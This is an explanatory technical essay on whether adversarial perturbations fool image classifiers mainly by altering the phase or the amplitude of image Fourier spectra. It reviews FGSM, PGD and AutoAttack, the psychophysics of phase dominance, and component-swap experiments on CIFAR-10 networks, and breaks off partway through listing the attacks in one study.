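# Adversarial perturbations and the phase and amplitude of image frequency spectra

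## Image spectra and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that uses the pixel values of a picture to give it a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those values that an attacker computes to make the classifier give a wrong label, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice, but it can make the classifier label a picture of a cat as a truck, often with high confidence.

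One way to study adversarial perturbations is to treat an image as a sum of waves. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) computes each wave's amplitude, which is its strength, and its phase, which is the angle that determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects largely by phase, which raises the question of whether an adversarial perturbation works by disturbing the phase, the amplitude, or neither in particular.

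### The spectrum of an image

Take a greyscale image $x$ of $N \times N$ pixels, with $h$ for the row and $w$ for the column. Its DFT, as Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, define it, is

$$X(u,v) = \sum_{h,\,w\,=\,0}^{N-1} x(h,w)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi i}{N}\,(hu+wv)\right),$$

and the inverse transform gives the pixels back exactly:

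$$x(h,w) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,\,v\,=\,0}^{N-1} X(u,v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\pi i}{N}\,(hu+wv)\right).$$

The indices $u$ and $v$ count the cycles that a wave makes down and across the picture. Each coefficient $X(u,v)$ is a complex number, which is to say a point in a plane, and its distance from the origin and its angle describe it completely:

$$X = A\,e^{i\varphi}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\mathrm{Re}(X)^2 + \mathrm{Im}(X)^2}.$$

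The distances $A$ make up the amplitude spectrum (some papers write "magnitude spectrum") and the angles $\varphi$ make up the phase spectrum. Papers in this area usually write $\varphi = \arctan(\mathrm{Im}/\mathrm{Re})$. This is slightly imprecise because the ratio is the same for $1+i$ and $-1-i$, which point in opposite directions. Code needs the two-argument arctangent, which uses the signs of both the real and imaginary parts.

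The coefficient $X(0,0)$ is the sum of all the pixels, so it represents the overall brightness. Low frequencies are waves with only a few cycles across the picture, and they carry broad shading and large shapes. High frequencies change from light to dark within a pixel or two, and they carry sharp edges, fine texture and grain. Indices above $N/2$ represent negative frequencies, so the fastest wave along either side of a 32-pixel image makes 16 cycles. Plots of a spectrum usually put zero frequency at the centre, with frequency increasing outwards. Setting everything outside a central disc to zero removes the high frequencies and blurs the picture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*.

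Because pixel values are real numbers, the DFT represents each wave in an image as the sum of two complex waves that rotate in opposite directions, and the coefficients at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ are complex conjugates. Wang (2021) notes in lecture slides on image processing that the amplitude is therefore the same at both frequencies and the phase has the opposite sign. Half of the spectrum repeats the other half, so the $N^2$ complex coefficients of an image with $N^2$ pixels contain only $N^2$ independent real numbers, rather than $2N^2$. A change to the phase at one frequency must be matched by the opposite change at its mirror image, or the inverse transform will return complex pixel values.

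The DFT takes one number per pixel, but a colour image has three (red, green and blue), so researchers such as Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DAT*, apply it to each channel separately. "The phase of the image" then means three phase spectra, one for each channel.

The waves in a photograph differ greatly in strength. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece, with no buildings or roads, and averaged each amplitude spectrum over all orientations. Amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, and power, which is amplitude squared, as $1/f^2$. By this rule, a wave with 16 cycles across the picture has 1/16 the amplitude and 1/256 the power of a wave with one cycle.

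Field argues that this should hold roughly on average. If scenes have the same relative contrast whatever the viewing distance, every octave (every doubling of frequency) must hold the same energy. Each octave covers four times as much of the frequency plane as the octave below it, so the power at each point must drop to a quarter. Six pictures are a small sample, and Field names a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. But *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022), which averages the spectra of 12,000 patches from the van Hateren collection of natural images, also reports a power slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency. The same absolute change can therefore be tiny compared with a low-frequency coefficient but larger than a high-frequency one.

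### A spectrum worked by hand

Four samples in a row are enough to do the whole calculation. Let $x = (4, 3, 2, 1)$, a strip that darkens from left to right. With $N = 4$, the exponential factor is always $1$, $-i$, $-1$ or $i$, and the one-dimensional sums are short.

| $u$ | $X(u)$ | Amplitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 10 | 0° |
| 1 | 4 − 3i − 2 + i = 2 − 2i | 2.83 | −45° |
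| 2 | 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 0° |
| 3 | 4 + 3i − 2 − i = 2 + 2i | 2.83 | +45° |

The coefficients at 1 and 3 are a mirrored pair, and the inverse transform merges them into a single cosine:

$$x(n) = 2.5 + 1.41\cos(90°n - 45°) + 0.5\cos(180°n).$$

At $n=0$ this gives 2.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 4, and at $n=1$ it gives 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 3. The other two samples are 2 and 1. The −45° phase puts the peak of the slow wave halfway between the first two samples.

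Changing that phase to −135° (and its partner's to +135°) while keeping every amplitude the same turns the strip into (2, 3, 4, 1), so the brightest sample moves from first place to third. Doubling the slow wave's amplitude instead, with its phase still at −45°, gives (5, 4, 1, 0), which increases the contrast but leaves the light and dark ends where they were.

### How attackers find a perturbation

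Training a classifier means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also require the altered image to be a valid image, and count the attack as successful only if the classifier's top label changes. Together these rules form a threat model. Some experiments cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation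 (the $\ell_2$ norm) instead of its largest entry. In the usual "white-box" setting, the attacker knows the weights and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why changes of 3% suffice, using a linear unit that multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays fixed, and even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

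The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the adversarial image in one step as $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, $\epsilon$, and requires only one gradient computation. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no attack within the same limit would increase it more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, reduces any pixel change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better.

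Adversarial training defends a network by generating adversarial examples against it as it learns and teaching it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing weights that minimise the maximum loss an attacker can cause. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate under the strongest attack they tried.

That last figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), on clean and FGSM-perturbed images from CIFAR-10. It scored 87.4% against FGSM and 3.4% against PGD, both at 8/255.

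PGD can also give misleading results. Croce and Hein trace its failures to a fixed step size and to a loss whose gradient vanishes when the classifier is very confident. Their alternative, AutoAttack, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack, FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack. They tested it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Tests against only FGSM or a short run of PGD are therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

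### What the budget leaves open

These attacks all change pixels, and their budgets have no separate terms for phase or amplitude. An $\ell_2$ budget is equivalent to a limit on the total squared change to the spectrum, because by Parseval's theorem the sum of squared pixel changes equals the sum of squared changes to the Fourier coefficients, divided by the number of pixels. Within that total, the attacker can still choose which frequencies to change and whether to change a coefficient's amplitude or its phase.

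The strip (4, 3, 2, 1) shows that an attacker can choose to change mainly the amplitude or mainly the phase. Suppose the attacker may change each sample by at most 0.5. Adding (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) raises the amplitude of the slow wave from 2.83 to 4.24 and leaves its phase at −45°. Adding (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) shifts the phase to about −72° and raises the amplitude only to 3.16. Both perturbations change every sample by the full 0.5 and move the coefficient the same distance in the complex plane. So if real attacks damage one component more than the other, the imbalance must come from the image, the classifier, or how researchers measure damage.

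The standard tool for separating the two components is the component swap, which builds an image from the amplitude spectrum of one image and the phase spectrum of another. The two images can be unrelated. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), for instance, pairs the phase of each training image with the amplitude of another picked at random. For adversarial examples the two sources are the clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x_{\text{adv}}$, which gives an adversarial-phase image and an adversarial-amplitude image:

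$$x_{\text{AP}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(A(x)\,e^{i\varphi(x_{\text{adv}})}\right), \qquad x_{\text{AA}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(A(x_{\text{adv}})\,e^{i\varphi(x)}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse DFT. Tan and colleagues train classifiers on such images, and Li and colleagues test classifiers on them. The symmetry of the two spectra guarantees real pixel values, but nothing guarantees that a swapped image stays within the attacker's budget. Take the second perturbation of the strip, the one that mostly turns the phase. Its adversarial-phase version is about (3.45, 3.34, 2.55, 0.66), and two of those samples have moved by 0.55 when the limit was 0.5. The adversarial-amplitude version moves each sample by only 0.12.

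Researchers disagree about which property of the spectrum, if any, explains why adversarial perturbations succeed. Li and colleagues argue that they succeed by damaging phase, which carries most of an image's recognisable content. Tan and colleagues instead adopt a view from earlier work on swapped images, that convolutional networks rely on amplitude where people rely on phase, which leaves the networks vulnerable to changes that people ignore. Chen and colleagues look at frequency bands, and find that convolutional networks are most vulnerable at middle and high frequencies, while vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, are most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies.

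## Why phase carries most of what makes an image recognisable

Li and colleagues base their account of adversarial perturbations on the idea that phase holds most of an image's recognisable content. This idea comes from signal processing and is decades older than adversarial examples. Its standard source is *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981), which reviews evidence from photographs, speech and crystals and tries to explain it.

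### Swapped and phase-only pictures

Oppenheim and Lim took two photographs and combined the phase of each with the amplitude of the other. Each result looked most like the photograph that supplied its phase. They used only one pair of pictures, judged by eye, but the effect is not limited to that pair. *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images* (2003) gives another example, in which people usually see a tank when the phase comes from a tank and the amplitude from a flower.

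Another test discards one component altogether. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, Oppenheim, Lim, Kopec and colleagues (1979) set every amplitude in a photograph to one and kept the phases, then kept the amplitudes and set every phase to zero:

$$x_{\text{phase}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(e^{i\varphi}\right), \qquad x_{\text{amp}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(A\right).$$

The phase-only picture, which kept the original's phase but had every amplitude set to one, looked like a high-pass filtered version of the original with noise over it. Its contents were still recognisable. The amplitude-only picture was a small bright patch on a dark background. In their 1981 review, Oppenheim and Lim made the phase-only picture look more natural by replacing the ones with the average amplitude spectrum of five largely unrelated pictures.

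Speech behaves similarly. A recording of the sentence "Line up at the screen door" stayed intelligible with its phases alone but not with its amplitudes alone. The earliest case that Oppenheim and Lim found is from X-ray crystallography, where the detector records only amplitudes and researchers have to work out the phases. In 1961 Srinivasan combined the phases of one crystal structure with the amplitudes of a completely different one. The peaks in the resulting electron density map matched the atoms of the first structure much better than those of the second.

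### Edges and the alignment of waves

Oppenheim and Lim's main explanation is that phase reflects the location of "events" such as lines and points, which are much of what people recognise in a picture. The simplest support for this is the shift theorem. If a strip of $N$ samples moves $s$ places to the right, with the samples that leave one end returning at the other, then

$$x(n-s) \;\longleftrightarrow\; X(u)\,e^{-2\pi i\,us/N}.$$

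The extra factor has length one, so every amplitude stays the same. The phase of wave $u$ changes by $-360°\,us/N$, in proportion to its frequency. Moving the strip (4, 3, 2, 1) one place to the right gives (1, 4, 3, 2) and changes the slow wave's phase from −45° to −135° and the fast wave's from 0° to 180°. Both phases have to change for the pattern to move intact. Changing only the slow wave's phase gives the earlier strip (2, 3, 4, 1), which is not a shifted copy of (4, 3, 2, 1).

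So the position of a pattern depends on all its phases together, and its shape depends on how the phases relate to each other. An edge needs many waves to rise or fall at the same point. The table shows the sum of three waves that make 1, 3 and 5 cycles along a strip of 12 samples. Their amplitudes are 1, 1/3 and 1/5, following the $1/f$ rule for natural images. Sample $n$ is at angle $\theta = 30°n + 15°$, for $n = 0, \dots, 11$. The table gives the first six samples, measured from mid-grey, for three choices of phase. The last six are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

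| Arrangement | Formula | Samples 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Waves fall together | $\sin\theta + \frac13\sin3\theta + \frac15\sin5\theta$ | 0.69, 0.80, 0.78, 0.78, 0.80, 0.69 |
| Waves peak together | $\sin\theta - \frac13\sin3\theta + \frac15\sin5\theta$ | 0.22, 0.33, 1.25, 1.25, 0.33, 0.22 |
| Scrambled | $\sin\theta + \frac13\cos3\theta - \frac15\cos5\theta$ | 0.44, 0.61, 0.54, 1.39, 0.80, 0.07 |

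In the first row, all three waves fall through zero between samples 6 and 7. The brightness drops there from 0.69 to −0.69 in one step, which makes an edge between a light half and a dark half. Neighbouring samples among the first six differ by at most about 0.11. In the second row, the three crests coincide between samples 3 and 4 and make a bright line. In the third row, the change from light to dark takes several steps, and there is no clean edge or line. All three strips have the same amplitude spectrum and overall contrast.

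A Gaussian blur is the reverse case, since it changes the amplitudes but not the phases. It weakens the high frequencies, so edges soften but stay where they were. In 1979, Oppenheim and colleagues used this to restore a picture that had gone through an unknown blur of this kind. They set all its amplitudes to one and got the phase-only version of the sharp original.

This also helps explain why phase-only pictures look like line drawings. Setting every amplitude to one, which engineers call whitening, divides each coefficient by its own amplitude. Because amplitude falls with frequency, this strengthens the high frequencies most. If the three waves in the first row of the table have equal strength, the first six samples become 1.93, 0.71, 0.52, 0.52, 0.71 and 1.93. The edge grows and the flat areas beside it fade towards grey. *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision,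 illusion, and cognition* likewise describes the phase-only transformation as an edge-enhancing filter.

Oppenheim and Lim did not think whitening was the full explanation. The "filter" is different for each signal, and it also removes any important detail in the amplitude spectrum. A steady vowel, for example, is recognisable by a few resonances, which appear as peaks in the amplitude spectrum, and the phase-only version loses them. In a more extreme case, a signal with zero phase at every frequency has a single spike as its phase-only version, whatever the original signal was. Oppenheim and Lim suggested that phase-only signals stay intelligible when the original amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth", but they described none of the available justifications as general or conclusive.

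Some of those justifications are numerical. Oppenheim and Lim cite two analyses of random signals, in which coding phase takes more bits per coefficient than coding amplitude for the same average error, about 1.4 more in one analysis and 2 more in the other. These figures measure how much storing phase coarsely distorts the sample values, but random signals have no edges or objects, so the figures do not explain why people recognise things by phase.

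### What phase alone determines

A mathematical result sometimes appears in support of phase as well. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase or Magnitude*, proved that phase alone can determine a finite signal up to a scale factor. Take a signal of $N$ samples, the first of them not zero, and use the samples as the coefficients of a polynomial:

$$X(z) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,z^{-n}.$$

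Suppose none of the polynomial's roots lies on the unit circle and no two are reciprocals of each other. Then any other signal of at most $N$ samples with the same phase as $x$ at $N-1$ distinct frequencies between zero and the highest frequency is a positive multiple of $x$.

To prove this, let $y$ be a second signal with the same phases. Convolving $x$ with $y$ reversed in time subtracts one phase from the other in the Fourier domain, so the result has zero phase at those frequencies, which makes it symmetric. The roots of a symmetric polynomial come in reciprocal pairs. Since $x$ has no such pairs, each of its roots must pair with a root of the reversed $y$, so $y$ has the same root. The two polynomials therefore have the same roots and differ only by a constant factor.

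Hayes and colleagues rebuilt a 12 × 12 image from its phase, and the result was indistinguishable from the original. Oppenheim and Lim rebuilt a 128 × 128 pixel picture by alternately imposing the known phases and setting everything outside the picture's frame to zero. After 50 rounds, they could see no difference from the original.

These reconstructions need more phases than the ordinary DFT of an image provides. Oppenheim and Lim's version for pictures pads the picture with zeros and uses a transform of $2N \times 2N$ points. On the picture's own grid, the phases don't always determine the picture, even up to a scale factor. For example, the strips (4, 3, 2, 1) and (5, 4, 1, 0) have the same phase at all four frequencies of their DFT, but neither is a multiple of the other. Component swaps like the one Tan and colleagues use are done on the picture's own grid, so the phases don't limit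 the amplitudes in this way.

The same 1980 paper also gives conditions under which the amplitude spectrum determines a signal up to its sign and a shift, but Hayes and colleagues call these conditions very restrictive and say that few signals of practical interest meet them. The restriction largely disappears for images. Hayes showed in his doctoral thesis, also titled *Signal Reconstruction from Phase or Magnitude* (1981), that in most cases either phase or amplitude alone uniquely defines a finite signal in two or more dimensions.

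The number of dimensions matters because replacing a factor of the polynomial with its mirror image leaves every amplitude unchanged. A polynomial in one variable always splits into factors, so many different strips usually share the same amplitude spectrum. A polynomial in two variables usually does not split, so the only other picture with the same amplitude spectrum, apart from shifts and a change of sign, is usually the original rotated by 180°. Uniqueness is therefore not a reason to rank phase above amplitude for images.

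In practice, though, Hayes's methods for recovering a signal from its phase always worked when the conditions held, while his method for recovering it from amplitude seemed to need a first guess close to the correct signal.

### The similarity of amplitude spectra

Phase also matters more than amplitude because amplitude spectra differ little from one photograph to the next. If all photographs followed the $1/f$ rule exactly and had the same overall contrast, their amplitude spectra would not help tell them apart. This similarity is why Oppenheim and Lim could replace an image's true amplitudes with an average over other pictures and lose so little.

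They also cite a calculation by Srinivasan and Chandrasekaran on pairs of crystal structures. The correlation between the phase-only versions of two structures closely followed the correlation between the structures themselves. The correlation between the amplitude-only versions varied much less, so it was a poor indicator of whether two structures were alike.

Wichmann, Rosas and colleagues (2005) tested the same point on people. They replaced the power spectrum of each photograph in a collection of 1,476 with the collection's average. They then showed observers original and altered pictures for 13 to 167 milliseconds, each followed by a noise mask (a meaningless pattern that cuts short the processing of the picture). Observers needed 20 to 30 milliseconds to detect an animal with 75% accuracy, whether the pictures were original or altered. *Animal detection in natural scenes* (2010) reports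 two more experiments in which performance was again essentially independent of the power spectrum.

### Experiments that disturb phase

People can tolerate a lot of damage to phase. In *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006) asked people to look for animals in natural scenes with random phase noise added at every frequency. They varied the range of the noise from zero to ±180°, which leaves none of the original phase. *Phase information in the recognition of natural images* reported a related experiment with pairs of pictures, in which observers still chose the picture with the animal 75% of the time at ±120°, when chance was 50%.

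Phase noise also lowers a picture's local contrast, which could by itself make an animal harder to see. Wichmann and colleagues therefore reduced the contrast of intact pictures to match. People were better at detecting animals in these than in the pictures with phase noise, so the disruption of edges and object boundaries also makes animals harder to see.

In *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000) measured how little phase structure people need to notice it. On each trial, an observer saw three pictures with the same power spectrum for 300 milliseconds each. Two had completely random phases and one had partly random phases, and the observer had to pick the odd one out. Observers could do this once the phase noise was about 10% to 45% below full randomisation, depending on the picture. The study used only two observers, one of them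 an author, and 15 pictures.

The kurtosis of the whitened image predicted most of the variation between pictures, with a correlation of 0.93. Kurtosis is high when a few pixels have extreme values and the rest are near the average, as happens when waves line up at edges. The effect has to come from the phases of different waves relative to each other, as in the 12-sample strips. Thomson and colleagues point out that absolute phases cannot produce it, since shifting the image changes them all.

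The most direct test of the component swap on people gave a less clear-cut result. In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization of rapidly presented scenes* (Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues, 2019), 90 students judged whether scenes were unpleasant or neutral. The scenes were 320 greyscale photographs, 160 neutral and 160 showing injuries or disgusting things, each displayed for 33 milliseconds before a mask. One group saw the original pictures, a second saw pictures whose amplitude came from another picture of the same category, and a third saw pictures whose amplitude came from the opposite category. The correct answer was always the category of the picture that supplied the phase.

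Accuracy fell steeply in both groups that saw images with swapped amplitude spectra, which suggests that people did not use phase alone. For injuries, students who saw same-category amplitudes did slightly better than chance and those who saw opposite-category amplitudes did no better than chance, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. For disgusting scenes, the group with opposite-category amplitudes scored below chance, so their answers tended to follow the amplitude.

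Rhodes and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the swap itself, which breaks the match between amplitude and phase and covers the picture with cloudy noise. They measured how well the phases lined up at the strongest edges and found that both kinds of swap reduced this alignment by about the same amount. This disruption explains the general loss of accuracy but not the below-chance score. When the students saw the pictures for the same 33 milliseconds without a mask and rated how unpleasant they were, the ratings again followed the phase. Phase dominance therefore seems to hold when people have time to process a picture, and less reliably when a mask follows a brief exposure.

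### Textures, small windows and classifiers

Phase matters less in pictures that have no particular layout. Thomson and colleagues made two versions of one scene with the same power spectrum and different random phases, and blended one into the centre of the other. The result looked like a single texture with no visible boundary. For a random texture such as grain or cloud, an observer can learn nearly everything about the material from the amplitude spectrum, and the exact phases only determine which sample of it appears.

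Regular patterns are similar for a different reason. A pattern that repeats many times has most of its energy at a few frequencies, which give its spacing and direction. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* describes swapping phase and amplitude between symmetric and random patterns. Phase carried the structure of mirror-symmetric patterns and of patterns that repeated only twice along a line. As the number of repetitions grew, the structure became easier to see in the images that kept the symmetric pattern's amplitude.

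The balance between phase and amplitude also depends on how much of the signal the transform covers. All the swaps so far used one transform for the whole picture or sentence. Oppenheim and colleagues noted in 1979 that in speech synthesis that works on short stretches of sound, correct amplitudes with zero phase produce highly intelligible speech, while correct phases with equal amplitudes produce almost no intelligible speech.

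Photographs show the same reversal. Swapping patch by patch produces an image that looks like the source of the phase if the patches are large, but like the source of the amplitude if they are small enough. When each patch is one pixel, the amplitude is just the pixel's brightness. For larger patches, brightness is only part of the explanation. A patch that contains an edge has stronger waves than a blank one, so a grid of small amplitude spectra shows roughly where the edges are, unlike a single amplitude spectrum of the whole picture.

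A classifier can use information that people ignore. Rhodes and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes, on 80 amplitude measurements from each intact picture and no phase information. It separated injuries from neutral scenes with 75% accuracy and disgusting scenes from neutral ones with 70%. The researchers chose the machine's settings on the same pictures, so these figures may be slightly high, but they report that many other settings worked about as well.

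*Localized information is necessary for scene categorization* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) cites a computer model that sorted scenes into eight types using amplitude measurements without any locations. It was 86% accurate, where guessing would give 12.5%. Adding rough locations raised its accuracy only to 92%.

Vision scientists disagree about how much people use amplitude information. Guyader and colleagues (2004), in *Image phase or amplitude?*, argue that the amplitude spectrum is enough for rapid scene categorisation. According to Loschky and Larson, their evidence from people is that briefly showing one picture sped up categorisation of the next by 15 to 18 milliseconds, and that randomising the first picture's phases did not reduce this effect. The gain was small and the second picture's phases were intact, so the result does not show that anyone could name a scene from its amplitudes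 alone. Machines evidently can use amplitude alone, so Tan and colleagues' view of convolutional networks remains possible.

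## The view that attacks succeed by damaging phase

If phase holds most of what makes an object recognisable, changing it is an obvious way to attack a classifier. Small phase changes can soften or break an edge even when the amplitude of every wave stays the same. According to the phase view, attacks such as PGD succeed mostly by changing phase in ways that remove features needed for correct classification, and the accompanying amplitude changes matter much less.

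Li and colleagues write that adversarial attacks "disproportionately impact the patterns within the phase" and that the effect on amplitude is "relatively mild". They illustrate the claim with one image, attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, in which the phase pattern looks badly damaged and the amplitude pattern almost intact.

If attacks succeed by damaging phase, restoring an adversarial example's clean phase should undo most of the attack, while restoring only its clean amplitude should undo little. Researchers can test this on thousands of images, since one image can't establish a general rule.

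### What networks can learn from phase

Most of the evidence that phase matters for recognition comes from people. For the phase view to hold, phase must matter to classifiers too, and some of the best support for that comes from *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*. The researchers trained three copies of ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18. They trained the first on intact images, the second on phase-only images, and the third on images whose amplitude was replaced with that of another, randomly chosen training image.

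All three networks then labelled intact images. The network trained on intact images was 94.1% accurate. The one trained only on phase was 87.2% accurate, although a person could barely recognise its training images. The one trained on images with randomly swapped amplitudes was 92.7% accurate.

The researchers then kept the swapped images and changed the labels. Accuracy on intact images fell to 51.7% when each swapped image had the label of the picture that supplied its amplitude. It was 92.3% when each swapped image had both labels, so that the network could learn from either source. They conclude that phase holds most of the information needed for classification.

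These results show that a network can classify well by phase, but not that an ordinary network does so. Two of the training sets removed or scrambled the amplitude, so the network had to rely mostly on phase. The 51.7% is also far better than guessing among ten classes, so amplitude carries some information about the label. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021), which Li and colleagues cite as support for phase having richer content, concludes that convolutional networks rely more on amplitude unless their training discourages it.

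### The two sources behind the claim

Li and colleagues credit the finding about attacks to two earlier works. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Phase-aware Adversarial Defense for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, studied how adversarial perturbations interfere with the phase of an image. They report that ordinarily trained models are not robust enough against phase-level perturbations.

That finding concerns only phase. A network could be equally vulnerable to changes in phase and amplitude, and an attack that can change both could succeed by changing either.

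A later method for medical images, *PhaseAT* (2026), gives a concrete example of a phase-level perturbation. It leaves every amplitude $A$ as it was and adds an angle $\delta$ to each phase:

$$X' = A\,e^{i(\varphi+\delta)}.$$

The training procedure chooses phase shifts to raise the classifier's loss, limits how far any phase may turn, and gives more weight to the frequencies where the loss is most sensitive. The limit is on the angle, rather than on the change in pixel value as is usual. A network that fails against these perturbations is vulnerable to changes in phase, but comparing this with its vulnerability to changes in amplitude requires a second test with a matching limit on amplitude changes.

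Zhou and colleagues propose a defence that combines adversarial training against phase-level perturbations with a step that processes each image's amplitude before classification to reduce the perturbation there. They report that the combination significantly improves robust accuracy against several attacks, including adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. The amplitude processing would have little purpose if the amplitude of an adversarial example were nearly harmless, so the design fits a milder view than the one Li and colleagues draw from it.

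Two members of that team, Zhou and Wang, also worked on a later defence, described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Xu, Liu and colleagues treat both the phase and amplitude spectra as important. They write that noise easily manipulates the amplitude spectrum and that robustness requires dealing with this.

Li and colleagues' other source is *A Fourier-based framework for domain generalization* (2021), by a different Xu and colleagues. Domain generalisation means training a classifier on some kinds of picture, such as photographs and paintings, so that it copes with a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* describes this work as part of a line of research that replaces or mixes the amplitudes of training images, aiming to make networks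 learn more from phase and so cope better with a change of domain.

As described, the 2021 work supports the premise that phase holds content that survives a change of style. But sketches are not adversarial examples, so success on them is at most indirect evidence about whether attacks succeed by damaging phase. Li and colleagues also cite the work to show that a network tends to focus on phase when its training images have disturbed amplitudes, which is a better use of it.

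### Swap tests on ordinary networks

Tan and colleagues tested the comparison itself by swapping components. They trained three convolutional networks on clean CIFAR-10 images: ResNet-18, WideResNet-40-2 (which has more filters in each layer), and DenseNet (in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly). They attacked each network with FGSM and 20-step PGD, both at 8/255, and built the two swapped images from each adversarial example. The table gives the percentage of images that each network mislabelled.

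| Attack | Network | Clean | Adversarial example | Adversarial-phase image | Adversarial-amplitude image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 5.2 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 37.8 |
| PGD | WideResNet | 6.0 | 99.8 | 76.5 | 36.0 |
| PGD | DenseNet | 6.6 | 100.0 | 87.4 | 50.4 |
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 5.2 | 34.4 | 27.0 | 22.6 |
| FGSM | WideResNet | 6.0 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 21.5 |
| FGSM | DenseNet | 6.6 | 42.7 | 34.8 | 29.6 |

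(One sentence in the paper reverses the names of the two swapped images. The table follows the paper's equations.)

As expected under the phase view, the adversarial-phase images fooled the network more often in all six rows. The difference was large under PGD, at 37 to 41 percentage points. For ResNet-18, restoring the clean phase raised accuracy from almost zero to 62.2%, while restoring the clean amplitude raised it to only 23.6%.

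With FGSM, the adversarial-phase images again cause more errors than the adversarial-amplitude images, but only by four or five points. FGSM raises ResNet-18's error rate by 29.2 points over the clean rate. The adversarial-phase images keep 75% of that increase and the adversarial-amplitude images keep 60%. PGD raises the error rate by 94.7 points, of which the adversarial-phase images again keep 75% but the adversarial-amplitude images keep only 34%. The percentages for WideResNet are nearly the same. So "disproportionately" describes PGD on these networks well and FGSM much less well, even though both attacks have the same budget and follow the gradient of the same network.

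The percentages for each attack add up to more than 100, so they are not shares of a single total. An error rate counts wrong labels. It does not measure how far an attack has pushed an image past the point where the label changes, and PGD often pushes well past that point. A swapped image can therefore lose much of the attack's effect and still get the wrong label.

For many pictures, swapping in either the adversarial phase or the adversarial amplitude alone is enough to fool the network. Under PGD, DenseNet mislabelled 87.4% of the adversarial-phase images and 50.4% of the adversarial-amplitude images. These figures add up to 137.8%, so the network must have mislabelled both versions of at least 37.8% of the pictures.

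For many other images, neither the adversarial phase nor the adversarial amplitude was enough on its own to cause a misclassification. The complete adversarial examples reduced accuracy more than either kind of swapped image in every row. Under PGD, ResNet-18 correctly labelled 23.6% of the adversarial-phase images, compared with 0.1% of the complete adversarial examples. The attack optimizes its pixel changes jointly, and a swap preserves only part of their combined effect.

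The same is true for people when the perturbation is large enough to see. Tan and colleagues also ran PGD with a budget of 0.5, half the pixel range. People could barely recognise the adversarial images, but both swapped versions were easier to recognise.

A swap test shows how each component affects the label, but not how much of the perturbation each swapped image contains. The image with the adversarial phase may have a larger effect on the label partly because it keeps more of the perturbation.

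### Four attacks and three kinds of training

Li and colleagues ran the swap test with more kinds of attack and, more importantly, on networks with different training. All their networks were ResNet-18 and all their test images came from CIFAR-10. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and worked in quite different ways:

- PGD, with 20 steps.
- A version of the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which tries to raise the score of a wrong class above the score of the correct one.
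- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which uses random search.

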